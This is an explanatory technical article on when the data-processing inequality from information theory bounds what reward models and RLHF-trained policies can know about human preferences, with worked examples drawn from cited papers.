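# When the data-processing inequality applies to reward models and the policies trained on them

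## What are the training pipeline and the data-processing inequality?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then trains against the scores. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the result of processing a noisy record of some quantity cannot carry more information about that quantity than the record did. Researchers have applied the theorem to RLHF by treating the scoring model as the noisy record and the trained language model as the result of processing it.

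### The pipeline

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) divides the standard procedure into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, the generation of preference data, reward modelling, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. The procedure starts with a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the starting model, B.

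Next, a language model produces two responses, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, such as a request to summarise a news article, and a person picks the better one. The prompts, response pairs and choices make up the preference data, D. The choices depend on the target preferences, V, which are what the people giving feedback want. Nobody observes V directly.

Choices are noisy. Two people can disagree about the same pair, and one person can disagree with their own verdict of last week. Developers therefore need a model of how choices depend on quality, and the usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a numerical score, or reward, r(x, y), and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

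P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores make the choice a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 90%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. As Chen and colleagues point out, comparisons alone can never settle what that amount should be.

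The reward model, R, is a network that computes such scores. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe a common way to build one, which is to replace the final step of a language model, where its output becomes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a small layer that outputs a single number. Developers then fit the network by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Each comparison adds −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)) to the loss that training reduces, where y₊ is the response the person chose and y₋ is the other one. A comparison adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model scores the chosen response 2.2 points above the other, and about 2.3 if it scores the chosen response 2.2 points below.

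The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy, Π, is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. It normally begins as a copy of the starting model. Developers supply the RL prompts, X′. The policy generates responses to them, the reward model scores the responses, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

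A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons is unreliable on text unlike anything in them, so the objective also charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π₀, typically the starting model:

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each prompt it is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own responses, and the objective averages it again over prompts. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they differ more. The objective multiplies it by a positive number β to get the penalty. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. Moving to 90% on the better response raises the average reward by 0.4 and brings the divergence to 0.368 (with natural logarithms). At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.184, so the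 move improves the objective, but at β = 2 the penalty is 0.736, which exceeds the gain in reward. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, with the reference model's probabilities as one factor.

Developers can stop there or repeat the process, collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses and refitting the reward model. Chen and colleagues call the repeated version online RLHF and the version with a fixed set of comparisons offline RLHF.

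### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable V that takes the value v with probability p(v), it is

H(V) = Σ p(v) log₂ [1/p(v)],

in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469. For a less trivial case, suppose a reader favours one of four answer styles, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits, which is also the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the style by asking about the likeliest one first.

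Conditional entropy, H(V|R), is the uncertainty about V that remains, on average, after someone learns R. Mutual information is the difference:

I(V;R) = H(V) − H(V|R).

I(V;R) is 1 bit if V is a fair coin toss and R is an exact copy of it, and 0 if R is a separate toss. Mutual information is symmetric, so V carries as much information about R as R does about V. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. Reversibly relabelling either variable doesn't change it, so multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten doesn't affect how much information they carry about V.

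Mutual information is an average reduction in uncertainty, so a single observation can still leave an observer less certain than before. Suppose a reader wants a short answer if she is in a hurry or on her phone, and each of those independently has probability 1/2. Her wish for a short answer then has probability 3/4 and entropy 0.811 bits. Learning that she is on her phone reduces the entropy to 0. Learning that she is not on her phone raises it to 1 bit, because her wish then depends only on whether she is in a hurry. The two observations are equally likely, so the average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

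Conditional mutual information repeats the idea for someone who already has another variable in hand:

I(V;Π|R) = H(V|R) − H(V|R,Π).

I(V;Π|R) is the average number of bits that Π provides about V when R is already known. If V consists of two fair coin tosses, R equals the first toss and Π equals both, then I(V;Π|R) is 1 bit. When V is the target preferences, R the reward model and Π the policy, I(V;Π|R) is called the bypass information. It is the information about those preferences that the policy adds to what the reward model already provides.

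The bypass information is zero exactly when V and Π are conditionally independent given R, meaning that

p(v, π | r) = p(v | r) p(π | r)

for all values. Two tosses of a coin of unknown bias are a simple example. Heads on one toss makes a bias towards heads more likely, and with it heads on the other toss, so the tosses are dependent. Given the bias they are independent. Philosophers have a phrase for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces to Hans Reichenbach: the bias "screens off" one toss from the other.

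A Markov chain V → R → Π is three variables with this property, V and Π being conditionally independent given R. (Reinforcement learning also uses "Markov decision processes", which are a different thing.) A photocopy of a photocopy is an example, since the second copy has no access to the original except through the first. The definition is often written as a factorisation,

p(v, r, π) = p(v) p(r | v) p(π | r),

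in which the last factor does not mention v. Dividing both sides by p(r) turns this into the condition above, so the two definitions agree. Conditional independence is symmetric in V and Π, and the chain therefore works equally well backwards: if V → R → Π is a Markov chain, so is Π → R → V.

### The inequality and its proof

The data-processing inequality is the following theorem. If V → R → Π is a Markov chain, then

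I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;R).

*Lecture 4*, Xie's slides for an information theory course at Duke University, summarizes the inequality as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The manipulation may also be random. Π can be any function of R, or of R and any number of dice rolls, provided the dice are independent of V and R.

The proof computes one quantity in two ways. That quantity is I(V;R,Π), the information that R and Π jointly carry about V, which equals H(V) − H(V|R,Π). Subtracting H(V|R) and adding it back gives

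I(V;R,Π) = [H(V) − H(V|R)] + [H(V|R) − H(V|R,Π)] = I(V;R) + I(V;Π|R).

This is the chain rule for mutual information, which holds for any variables, Markov chain or not. It amounts to learning R first and then counting what Π adds. Learning Π first gives

I(V;R,Π) = I(V;Π) + I(V;R|Π).

The left-hand sides are the same, so for any three variables whatever,

I(V;Π) + I(V;R|Π) = I(V;R) + I(V;Π|R).

Only now does the Markov chain come in. It makes the last term, I(V;Π|R), equal to zero, which leaves

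I(V;Π) = I(V;R) − I(V;R|Π).

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(V;Π) is at most I(V;R), and the proof is complete.

The same lines show that the processing loses I(V;R|Π), the information R adds about V once Π is known. Equality holds when this is zero, and statisticians then call Π a sufficient statistic of R for V. Such a Π can discard much of R, as long as the discarded part adds no information about V once Π is known.

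Xie illustrates sufficiency with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, where the number of heads is sufficient for the bias. If three tosses gave two heads, the orders HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/3 whatever the bias is, so the order adds no information about the bias. Preference data have the same structure in the simple case where ten people compare the same two responses, each choosing independently with the same Bradley-Terry probability. The number who chose y₁ is then sufficient for the difference in scores, and a developer can discard the order of the votes without losing information about that difference. Keeping only the majority verdict loses information, because a 6-to-4 vote and a 10-to-0 vote are then recorded identically.

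The theorem can be applied repeatedly to longer chains. If the preference data D come before the reward model R, as in V → D → R → Π, applying the theorem twice gives I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;R) ≤ I(V;D).

### A bit through two noisy steps

Xie also gives a simple Markov chain to compute with. Let V be a fair bit. One noisy step copies V to R, flipping it with probability 0.1. A second step copies R to Π, also flipping it with probability 0.1, independently of V and the first flip.

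R agrees with V nine times in ten. The uncertainty that remains about V after seeing R is that of a 90/10 coin, 0.469 bits, so

I(V;R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Π agrees with V if neither step flips the bit or if both do, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An 82/18 coin has an entropy of 0.680 bits, and

I(V;Π) = 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits.

The missing 0.211 bits are I(V;R|Π), the loss term in the proof. Someone who has only Π and then obtains R gains that much information about V on average. Obtaining Π after R adds no information about V. If R is 1, the probability that V is 1 is 0.9, whether Π is 0 or 1. A disagreement between R and Π is evidence of a flip between them, not evidence about V.

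Noise of this kind allows a tighter bound than the general theorem gives. A step that flips a bit with probability δ passes on at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information that reaches it. With δ = 0.1, that is 64%, so I(V;Π) is at most 0.340 bits, close to the actual 0.320.

### Arrow diagrams

With three variables, conditional independence is easy to check from the probabilities. Real pipelines have more variables, and arrow diagrams help keep track of them. *Graphical Models* (Shalizi, 2016), a chapter of a statistics textbook, explains the method. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs to it from each variable it directly depends on. These variables are called its parents. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point. The joint distribution is then the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Much of what matters about independence can be determined from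 how the arrows meet at the middle of three linked variables.

In a chain V → R → Π, V and Π are generally dependent, but they are independent conditional on R. The data-processing inequality follows from this conditional independence.

In a common cause, V ← R → Π, the middle variable influences both ends. For example, the unknown bias of a coin is a common cause of two tosses. As in a chain, the ends are dependent but become independent given the middle variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no pattern of dependence and independence among three variables can distinguish a chain from a common cause. If R is a fair coin toss and V and Π are separate copies of it, each with an independent 0.1 chance of being flipped, then every combination of V, R and Π has the same probability as in the earlier chain of noisy bits, and I(V;Π) is again 0.320 bits. The data-processing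 inequality needs only the conditional independence, so it holds here too, even though V does not influence R.

A common effect, V → R ← Π, reverses the pattern. Two independent causes generally become dependent once we observe their effect. The online tutorial *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* illustrates this with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A sprinkler turns on at random, regardless of the weather, so seeing it on is no evidence about rain. But if we know the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler could have wet the grass.

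Xie quantifies the effect with two independent coin tosses, each scored 0 or 1, and their sum. The tosses share no information, but given the sum, they share half a bit on average. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals both tosses, so neither provides any further information about the other. A sum of 1, which occurs half the time, leaves both tosses uncertain, but learning one then determines the other, which provides one bit. Conditioning can therefore create dependence as well as remove it. Shalizi notes that conditioning on an indirect trace of the common effect is enough. For example, rain and the sprinkler also become dependent given the wet shoes of someone who has crossed the lawn.

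These patterns combine into a rule for diagrams of any size. To find out whether two variables are independent given a set S of other variables, we check every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. S closes a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain, or a common cause, on that path. A common effect closes a path by itself, unless S contains the effect or something downstream of it. If all the paths are closed, the two variables are independent given S, whatever the probabilities in the diagram. If any path is open, the variables can be dependent. They may still be independent if influences along two open paths cancel exactly, but that takes a coincidence in the probabilities.

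### The argument about RLHF

Swamy and colleagues set out to explain a puzzle that arises when the inequality is applied to RLHF. Several methods train a policy directly on the comparisons, yet training a reward model first tends to give better results. That looks odd if the reward model can only lose information from the data, and if generating responses from the policy during reinforcement learning cannot create any.

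The informal argument is that the policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model, so V → R → Π is a Markov chain. By the data-processing inequality, the policy then cannot contain more information about those preferences than the reward model does.

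## What do the variables in the chain stand for?

The informal argument treats people's preferences, the reward model and the policy as three random variables. Each term can refer to several mathematical objects, and Swamy and colleagues apply the theorem without saying which they mean. The choice matters because the bound on the same training run can be informative under one reading and vacuous under another.

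### Why V has to be random

Mutual information measures a reduction in uncertainty, so the inequality is informative only if V is uncertain. If V has a single fixed value, H(V) and H(V|R) are both zero. I(V;R) is then zero for every R, and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 however good or bad the reward model is.

Treating V as fixed is ordinary in statistics. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) explain in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* that frequentist statisticians regard an unknown parameter as a fixed number and use probability only for how often something would happen over repeated samples. A frequentist can ask how far a reward model is from people's true preferences, but not how many bits it carries about them. Bayesian statisticians give every unknown quantity a prior, a probability distribution that describes someone's beliefs before seeing the data. In *Consequentialist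 Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat the designer's true reward function this way, modeling it as random because the AI agent doesn't know it. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) instead models the uncertainty of the agent's designer.

I(V;R) depends on the prior over V. In the earlier example of a fair bit copied with a 0.1 chance of error, it was 0.531 bits. If V is instead 1 with probability 0.99, the same copying process gives only 0.025 bits, because there is little left to learn about V.

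R and Π also have to be random variables. I(V;R) is an average over the preferences people might have had, the choices they might have made and the models that training might have produced, so it can't be calculated from a single trained reward model, which is one particular set of numbers.

### Whose preferences, and about what?

V can be a parameter of a population's preferences. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) give each annotator a separate reward function and draw an annotator at random for each comparison. They prove that no algorithm can recover the average reward for every such population, even from unlimited comparisons and with only two annotators and two responses.

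For example, in one population of two annotators, both score y₁ higher than y₂ by 0.405, so each picks it 60% of the time. In another, one annotator scores y₁ higher by 6.91 and picks it 99.9% of the time, while the other scores it lower by 1.38 and picks it 20.1% of the time. A randomly drawn annotator picks y₁ 60% of the time in both populations, but the average gap in scores is 0.405 in the first and 2.76 in the second. Widening the 6.91 gap further would raise the average without limit but hardly change how often y₁ is picked.

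Pooled comparisons reveal how often each response wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning from a mixed group implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average win rate against the others. Enough comparisons therefore determine V as precisely as we like if V is the population's win rates, but if V is the population's average reward, some uncertainty can remain no matter how many we collect.

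V can also be the reward function that the designer intended. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function that a designer writes as an observation of the intended one. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so the reward function she writes gives no information about how bad she would consider driving through it. Under this reading, V covers every situation the system might meet, including those that don't appear in any comparison.

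Marklund and colleagues state the corresponding bound for a designer who encodes information about the true reward r* in a message M of k bits, and an agent that constructs its reward function r̂ from M alone. Then r* → M → r̂ is a Markov chain, so k ≥ I(r*;r̂). In RLHF the message is the preference data, so a reward model that carries a million bits about the designer's intentions requires at least a million bits of data.

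Finally, V can be the true quality of a single response, or the true difference in quality between two. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses a comparison in which the log-odds of choosing y₁ are η + aΔ. Here Δ is the difference in reward the rater would find after careful thought, a is the attention the rater gives to it, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. If η is zero and Δ is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the choice has an entropy of 1 bit at any level of attention. But it carries 0.473 bits about Δ when a = 1, 0.007 bits when a = 0.1, and none when a = 0. An even split of votes can therefore mean that two responses are equally good, or that the difference was too hard to notice.

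Bits of information about one response can't be compared with bits about a whole reward function. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) concerns the first kind, namely the information that a reward model's internal representation of an input retains about the human ranking of that input. The Markov chain is also harder to justify for single responses, because the text of a response affects its true quality, its score and the probability that the policy gives it. Two responses with the same score can differ in ways that affect both quality and probability, so quality and probability can remain dependent even when the score is known.

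### Weights, function or scores?

How much information the reward model might retain depends on how much the labels contain. Suppose the preference data consist of 50,000 comparisons. V determines which response would win each comparison if people made no errors, and noise reverses each recorded choice independently with probability 0.25. Developers select the prompts and responses without regard to V.

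The 50,000 binary choices have a total entropy of at most 50,000 bits. Some of that is pure noise: even someone who knew V exactly would face 0.811 bits of uncertainty about each choice, or 40,564 bits in all. The remainder is the most that the data can carry about V:

I(V;D) ≤ 50,000 × (1 − 0.811) ≈ 9,400 bits.

That ceiling is a little over a kilobyte. The data reach it only if the error-free verdicts are as unpredictable as 50,000 fair coin tosses. If people's preferences about brevity predict their verdicts on half of the pairs, the true figure is lower.

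The ceiling depends on how the noise is spread across comparisons as well as on its average. If 25,000 easy comparisons have a 5% error rate and 25,000 hard ones have a 45% error rate, the average is still 25%, but the ceiling rises to about 18,000 bits, nearly all of it from the easy comparisons. Xing proves a related result, in which learning is limited by the total information that passes through raters' attention rather than by the number of labels.

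Now let R be the reward model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Seven billion 16-bit weights can store about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, over two million times what is needed to record all 50,000 choices, so they could hold everything in the labels, including the errors.

Sixteen bits per weight is a generous estimate of capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which can only be memorized, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Their models had at most 1.5 billion weights, but at the same rate a model with seven billion would hold 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, still half a million times as many as the labels need.

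A network's capacity, however, is a poor guide to how much information training puts into it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main network unchanged. It measures how much better the adapter compresses the answers it trained on than comparable unseen answers, then subtracts the result for control adapters. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, while reinforcement learning to the same accuracy stored about 57. Both figures measure information about training examples, not about preferences.

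R can instead be the function that the weights compute, which assigns a score to every pair of prompt and response. Different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the scores. If developers use the reward model only to score responses, two sets of weights that compute the same function have the same effect on the policy.

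On the narrowest reading, R is the scores the policy receives during training. Suppose the reward model has memorised that people preferred the shorter of two summaries of a certain news article. The reward model, as a function, contains this information because it scores the shorter summary higher. But if the article is not among the RL prompts, and the memorised choice doesn't affect the scores of other summaries, the scores the policy receives contain no information about that preference.

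The choice of R can determine whether the inequality is useful. Let V be two independent fair coin tosses, one for whether people prefer short summaries and one for whether they prefer metric units in recipes. The reward model learns both perfectly, but the RL prompts ask only for summaries. The weights and the function each carry 2 bits about V, and the scores carry 1. If R is the weights or the function, the inequality limits I(V;Π) to 2 bits, which V's entropy already guarantees. If R is the scores, the limit is 1 bit, provided that the policy has no other source of information about V.

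The narrowest reading of R, as the scores alone, gives a tighter bound because I(V;R) is smaller, but it works only if the scores account for all the information about V that reaches the policy. If a developer also copied some of the reward model's weights into the policy, the policy could learn about recipes even if no recipe was scored. V → R → Π could still be a Markov chain with R as the weights, but not with R as the scores. The number of bits in the scores also depends on which responses they refer to and how finely they grade them. For tasks with a right-or-wrong reward, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts the relevant information at no more than one bit per sampled answer.

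### Weights, distribution or text?

Π can likewise be the policy's weights, the response distribution that the weights compute, or text that someone samples from that distribution. Each is a processed version of the one before, with sampling adding fresh randomness, so

I(V;text) ≤ I(V;distribution) ≤ I(V;weights).

A few sampled answers can carry much less information than the policy's distribution over answers. Let V be a fair bit for whether people prefer short answers, and suppose that training produces a policy that writes a short answer 90% of the time if they do and 10% of the time if they don't. The distribution reveals V completely, so it carries 1 bit about V. One sampled answer carries 0.531 bits, and two together carry 0.742. With enough samples, the total gets as close to 1 bit as we like. An upper bound on the information in the weights also applies to text sampled from the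 policy, but a few uninformative samples are weak evidence of what the weights contain.

Information can also disappear between the reward function and the response distribution. For the objective with a KL penalty, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the best policy as

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Adding a constant c to the score of every response to x multiplies the top of the fraction by exp(c/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, and the two cancel. With two responses that the reference model considers equally likely and β = 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0 give the better response a probability of 88%. Rewards of 6 and 5 do exactly the same.

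To express the loss in bits, suppose people also mark responses on an absolute scale and the reward model learns to reproduce the marks. Let V be two fair coin tosses. The first determines which of two responses is better, and the second determines whether their marks are 6 and 5 or 1 and 0. The reward function carries both bits, but the best policy carries only the first, because it behaves the same way whether both responses are good or both are poor.

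Comparisons alone could not have supplied the bit of information about the overall level, but the level can still be meaningful. *KTO* (2024) proves that, in a model where people judge each response against a fixed reference point, adding a constant to every score can change how they value the responses.

At the exact optimum, these constants are all that is lost. Rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

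and the last term is the same for every response to x. Someone who knows the reference model and β could therefore recover every difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. A real policy trains on a limited set of prompts and stops short of the optimum, so it can lose more.

### When the information is infinite

The examples so far involve variables with finitely many values. Theorists often treat weights and scores as real numbers, and mutual information can then be infinite. For example, let V be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let R = 2V. The first k binary digits of V behave like k independent fair coin tosses, and R determines all of them. I(V;R) is therefore at least k bits for every k, so it is infinite.

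*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) extends this to continuous variables linked by any function that is continuous somewhere, including a deep network. If the policy is in turn a one-to-one function of R, the data-processing inequality becomes ∞ ≤ ∞, which is correct but doesn't distinguish a careful reward model from a careless one.

A deterministic map doesn't always have this effect. *GILBO* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) gives the example of a function that outputs only the sign of a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The sign carries exactly 1 bit about the number, because the function sends infinitely many inputs to each output. The effect occurs when the output preserves arbitrarily fine differences in the input.

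A milder version of the same problem can occur with finite data. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), when a deterministic network with certain common designs receives one of finitely many inputs, the information in its layers is finite but doesn't depend on the weights. Distinct inputs almost always produce distinct outputs, and mutual information ignores how close together the outputs are. In RLHF, for example, the 50,000 choices could be written as 0s and 1s after a binary point, giving one real number between 0 and 1. A single infinitely precise score could therefore contain the entire record of choices, though no training procedure would respond to its 50,000th digit.

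Computers can't store such a score. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so it carries at most 16 bits. Alemi and Fischer calculate that rounding their uniform number to the standard 32-bit format leaves 26 bits: 1 for the sign, 2 on average for the scale and 23 for the remaining digits. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) applies the idea to whole networks, whose states on a computer are discrete. This means the information can be calculated exactly, but at ordinary precision the result is uninformative because so few inputs share a state. The paper therefore uses networks with deliberately coarse numbers.

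Noise is the other repair. If V has a normal distribution with variance 1, and R is V plus independent normal noise with variance s, then

I(V;R) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/s).

This is 3.3 bits at s = 0.01 and 6.6 bits at s = 0.0001. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) describes a version for neural networks, in which researchers add random noise to the internal representations during training. With both repairs, the answer depends on the amount of rounding or noise, so that amount should be what the pipeline really contains, not one that a theorist chooses for convenience.

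In RLHF, the human raters are a natural source of both, because their choices are binary and sometimes wrong. If the reward model learns about V only from the 50,000 comparisons, I(V;R) is at most about 9,400 bits, even if V is continuous and every later step is exact.

### RLHF as an encoder and a decoder

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, Findings of the ACL, 2025) describes the whole pipeline as an autoencoder, a system that converts an input into an internal code and then tries to reconstruct the input from that code. The encoder is the process of collecting comparisons and training the reward model, and the code is the reward model itself. The decoder is reinforcement learning, which turns the reward model into a language model whose behaviour should match human preferences.

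The variables used by Qiu and colleagues fit the readings above. For V, they take the population reading and use the response distribution p_H of an idealised person who perfectly reflects collective human preferences, together with a reward function r_H that generates it. R is the function r_RM that the reward model computes, and Π is the language model's response distribution p_LM. Both are random variables whose values are whole functions. Qiu and colleagues do not include either network's weights, and they do not treat the scores received in training or the sampled text as the variables of interest.

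Here, each comparison in the preference data D yields a number with random error for how much better one response seems than the other, instead of the binary choice in the calculation above. A comparison can therefore carry more than one bit, although the error still limits how much we can learn about r_H from a person's judgement.

Qiu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem rather than a data-processing bound. They assume that, as the data grow, the reward of any one response comes to determine the reward of any other under the trained reward model, and that the policy exactly maximises average reward plus an entropy bonus. Under these assumptions, differences in r_RM converge to differences in r_H, and p_LM converges to p_H. The theorem describes the limit in which the code loses no relevant information, whereas the data-processing inequality also applies to a finite set of comparisons.

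An entropy bonus replaces the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the best policy is proportional to exp[r_RM(y)/β], with no factor from the starting model B. The analysis also fixes a single prompt, so there is no separate variable for the RL prompts X′. Because the decoder includes neither B nor X′, human preferences can affect the policy only through the reward model.

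## Which independence assumptions does the inequality need?

Real policies have several inputs besides the reward model, unlike the policy in Qiu and colleagues' model. The training pipeline involves two data-processing inequalities with separate conditions, and whether they apply depends on what each stage of training uses.

### One condition for each stage

The first inequality covers the training of the reward model:

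I(V;R) ≤ I(V;D), if V and R are independent given D.

The second covers the training of the policy:

I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;R), if V and Π are independent given R.

Each condition restricts what a training stage may use. Reward modelling may use the preference data and random numbers unrelated to V, but not a second source of information about V, such as human ratings that are not in D. Counting those ratings as part of D restores the condition but makes I(V;D) larger. Policy training may use the reward model and fresh random numbers, but not the preference data or any other input that adds information about V beyond what R provides.

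The second inequality can hold when the first fails. Let V be the two fair bits from the earlier example, the first for short summaries and the second for metric units. Suppose the preference data reveal only the first bit, but the reward model starts from a pretrained network whose weights encode the second and retains it through training. Then I(V;R) is 2 bits and I(V;D) is 1 bit, so the first inequality fails. But if policy training uses nothing except this reward model, I(V;Π) is still at most I(V;R), regardless of where the reward model got its information.

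Suppose the reward model R trains only on the preference comparisons D, while the policy Π trains on both D and the reward model's scores. The policy can then recover information about V that the reward model lost, so I(V;Π) can exceed I(V;R). The inequality I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;D) requires only that V and Π be independent given D. This is still true here if D is the only source of information about V in either training stage.

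These conditions limit information about V, so a developer could let policy training read the dates on which people made their choices, as long as the dates add nothing about V once R is known. An input that is independent of V can still violate the conditions. Suppose V is a fair bit and R is a copy of V that is flipped if a fair coin lands heads. Neither R nor the coin alone carries any information about V, but a policy that depends on both can undo the flip and recover V. The random numbers used in policy training therefore have to be independent of V and R jointly, which means it isn't safe to reuse the ones that went into the reward model.

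Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, state conditions of this kind outright. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The policy sees M comparisons and the prompt, then picks an admissible response. They assume that

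- the choice of which pairs to compare is independent of the rewards and of the prompt,
- the prompt is independent of the rewards and of the comparison data,
- the base policy is "reward-blind", so its choice of response is independent of the rewards, and
- the policy's own randomness is independent of the rewards, given the data and the prompt.

Together these leave the comparisons as the policy's only source of information about the true rewards. The policy's expected reward then exceeds μ by at most

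σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the average KL divergence from the base policy, in natural-log units. The policy may use the comparisons directly, so the limit holds however developers fit the reward model. In the terms used here, D sets the ceiling, not R.

The two terms in the minimum rest on different assumptions. The first assumes a reward-blind base policy, which earns μ on average, and a normally distributed reward, whose average can rise by at most σ√(2K) when the policy moves away from the base by K. The second assumes that a response that appears in no comparison has expected reward μ, whatever the data and the prompt are, so any gain must come from the compared responses. There are at most 2M of these, about 2pM of which are admissible, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by roughly σ√(2 log N). With σ = 1, p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the gain is at most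 3.6, no matter how far the policy moves.

With no comparisons, the limit is zero. A starting model that already favoured good responses would beat μ without any, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Aouad and colleagues generate responses in their experiments with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which very likely already favours good responses. Their square-root-of-log law still fits the results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. One likely reason is that they study improvement over the reference policy, which excludes the quality that policy started with.

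### How far the policy can exceed the reward model

The proof of the data-processing inequality began with an identity that holds for any three variables. Moving one term to the other side gives

I(V;Π) = I(V;R) + I(V;Π|R) − I(V;R|Π).

The policy's information equals the reward model's information, plus the bypass information, minus whatever part of the reward model's information the policy lost. This loss is never negative, so the policy's information can exceed the reward model's by at most the bypass information. It exceeds the reward model's whenever the bypass information is greater than the loss.

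Conditional independence is therefore sufficient but not necessary, because the inequality holds whenever the loss is at least as large as the bypass. Suppose V is three fair bits, R reveals the first two, and Π reveals only the third. Then I(V;Π) = 1 and I(V;R) = 2, so the inequality holds even though all of the policy's information about V bypassed the reward model. Finding that a policy has less information about V than its reward model is therefore no evidence that the policy's information came through the reward model.

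There are useful conditions between full independence and the bare inequality. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) describes one in terms of "unique information", a measure of what one variable carries about a target that another variable lacks. The policy has no unique information about V, relative to R, exactly when there is some variable Π′ such that

- the pair (V, Π′) has the same joint distribution as (V, Π), and
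- V → R → Π′ is a Markov chain.

The bound I(V;Π) ≤ I(V;R) holds even if V → R → Π is not a Markov chain, as long as someone with only the reward model R could have produced a stand-in policy Π′ that is as informative about V as the real policy Π. In that case, I(V;Π) = I(V;Π′) ≤ I(V;R).

For example, V is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two groups of raters each report it with a 10% error rate, their errors being independent. The reward model R copies one group's report and the policy Π copies the other's. R and Π each carry 0.531 bits about V and together carry 0.742, so the bypass information is 0.211 bits. The policy doesn't get its information from the reward model, but R has the same joint distribution with V as Π does, so R can serve as the stand-in Π′. The loss is also 0.211 bits, so it cancels the bypass information.

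By a theorem of David Blackwell, the stand-in condition holds exactly when someone with R can do at least as well as someone with Π in any decision problem where the aim is to predict V. The inequality can hold without this condition. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, 2017) notes that one noisy channel can carry less information than another for every distribution of inputs without being a garbled version of it.

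A policy's output Π can satisfy the data-processing inequality and still predict V better than R does. Suppose R equals V with probability 0.6 and is blank otherwise, while Π is a copy of V with a 10% error rate. If V is a fair bit, R carries 0.6 bits of information about V and Π carries 0.531. R also carries at least as much information as Π under any other prior. But for a fair bit, the best guess based on R is right 80% of the time, because a blank forces a random guess, while the best guess based on Π is right 90% of the time.

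### The realistic diagram

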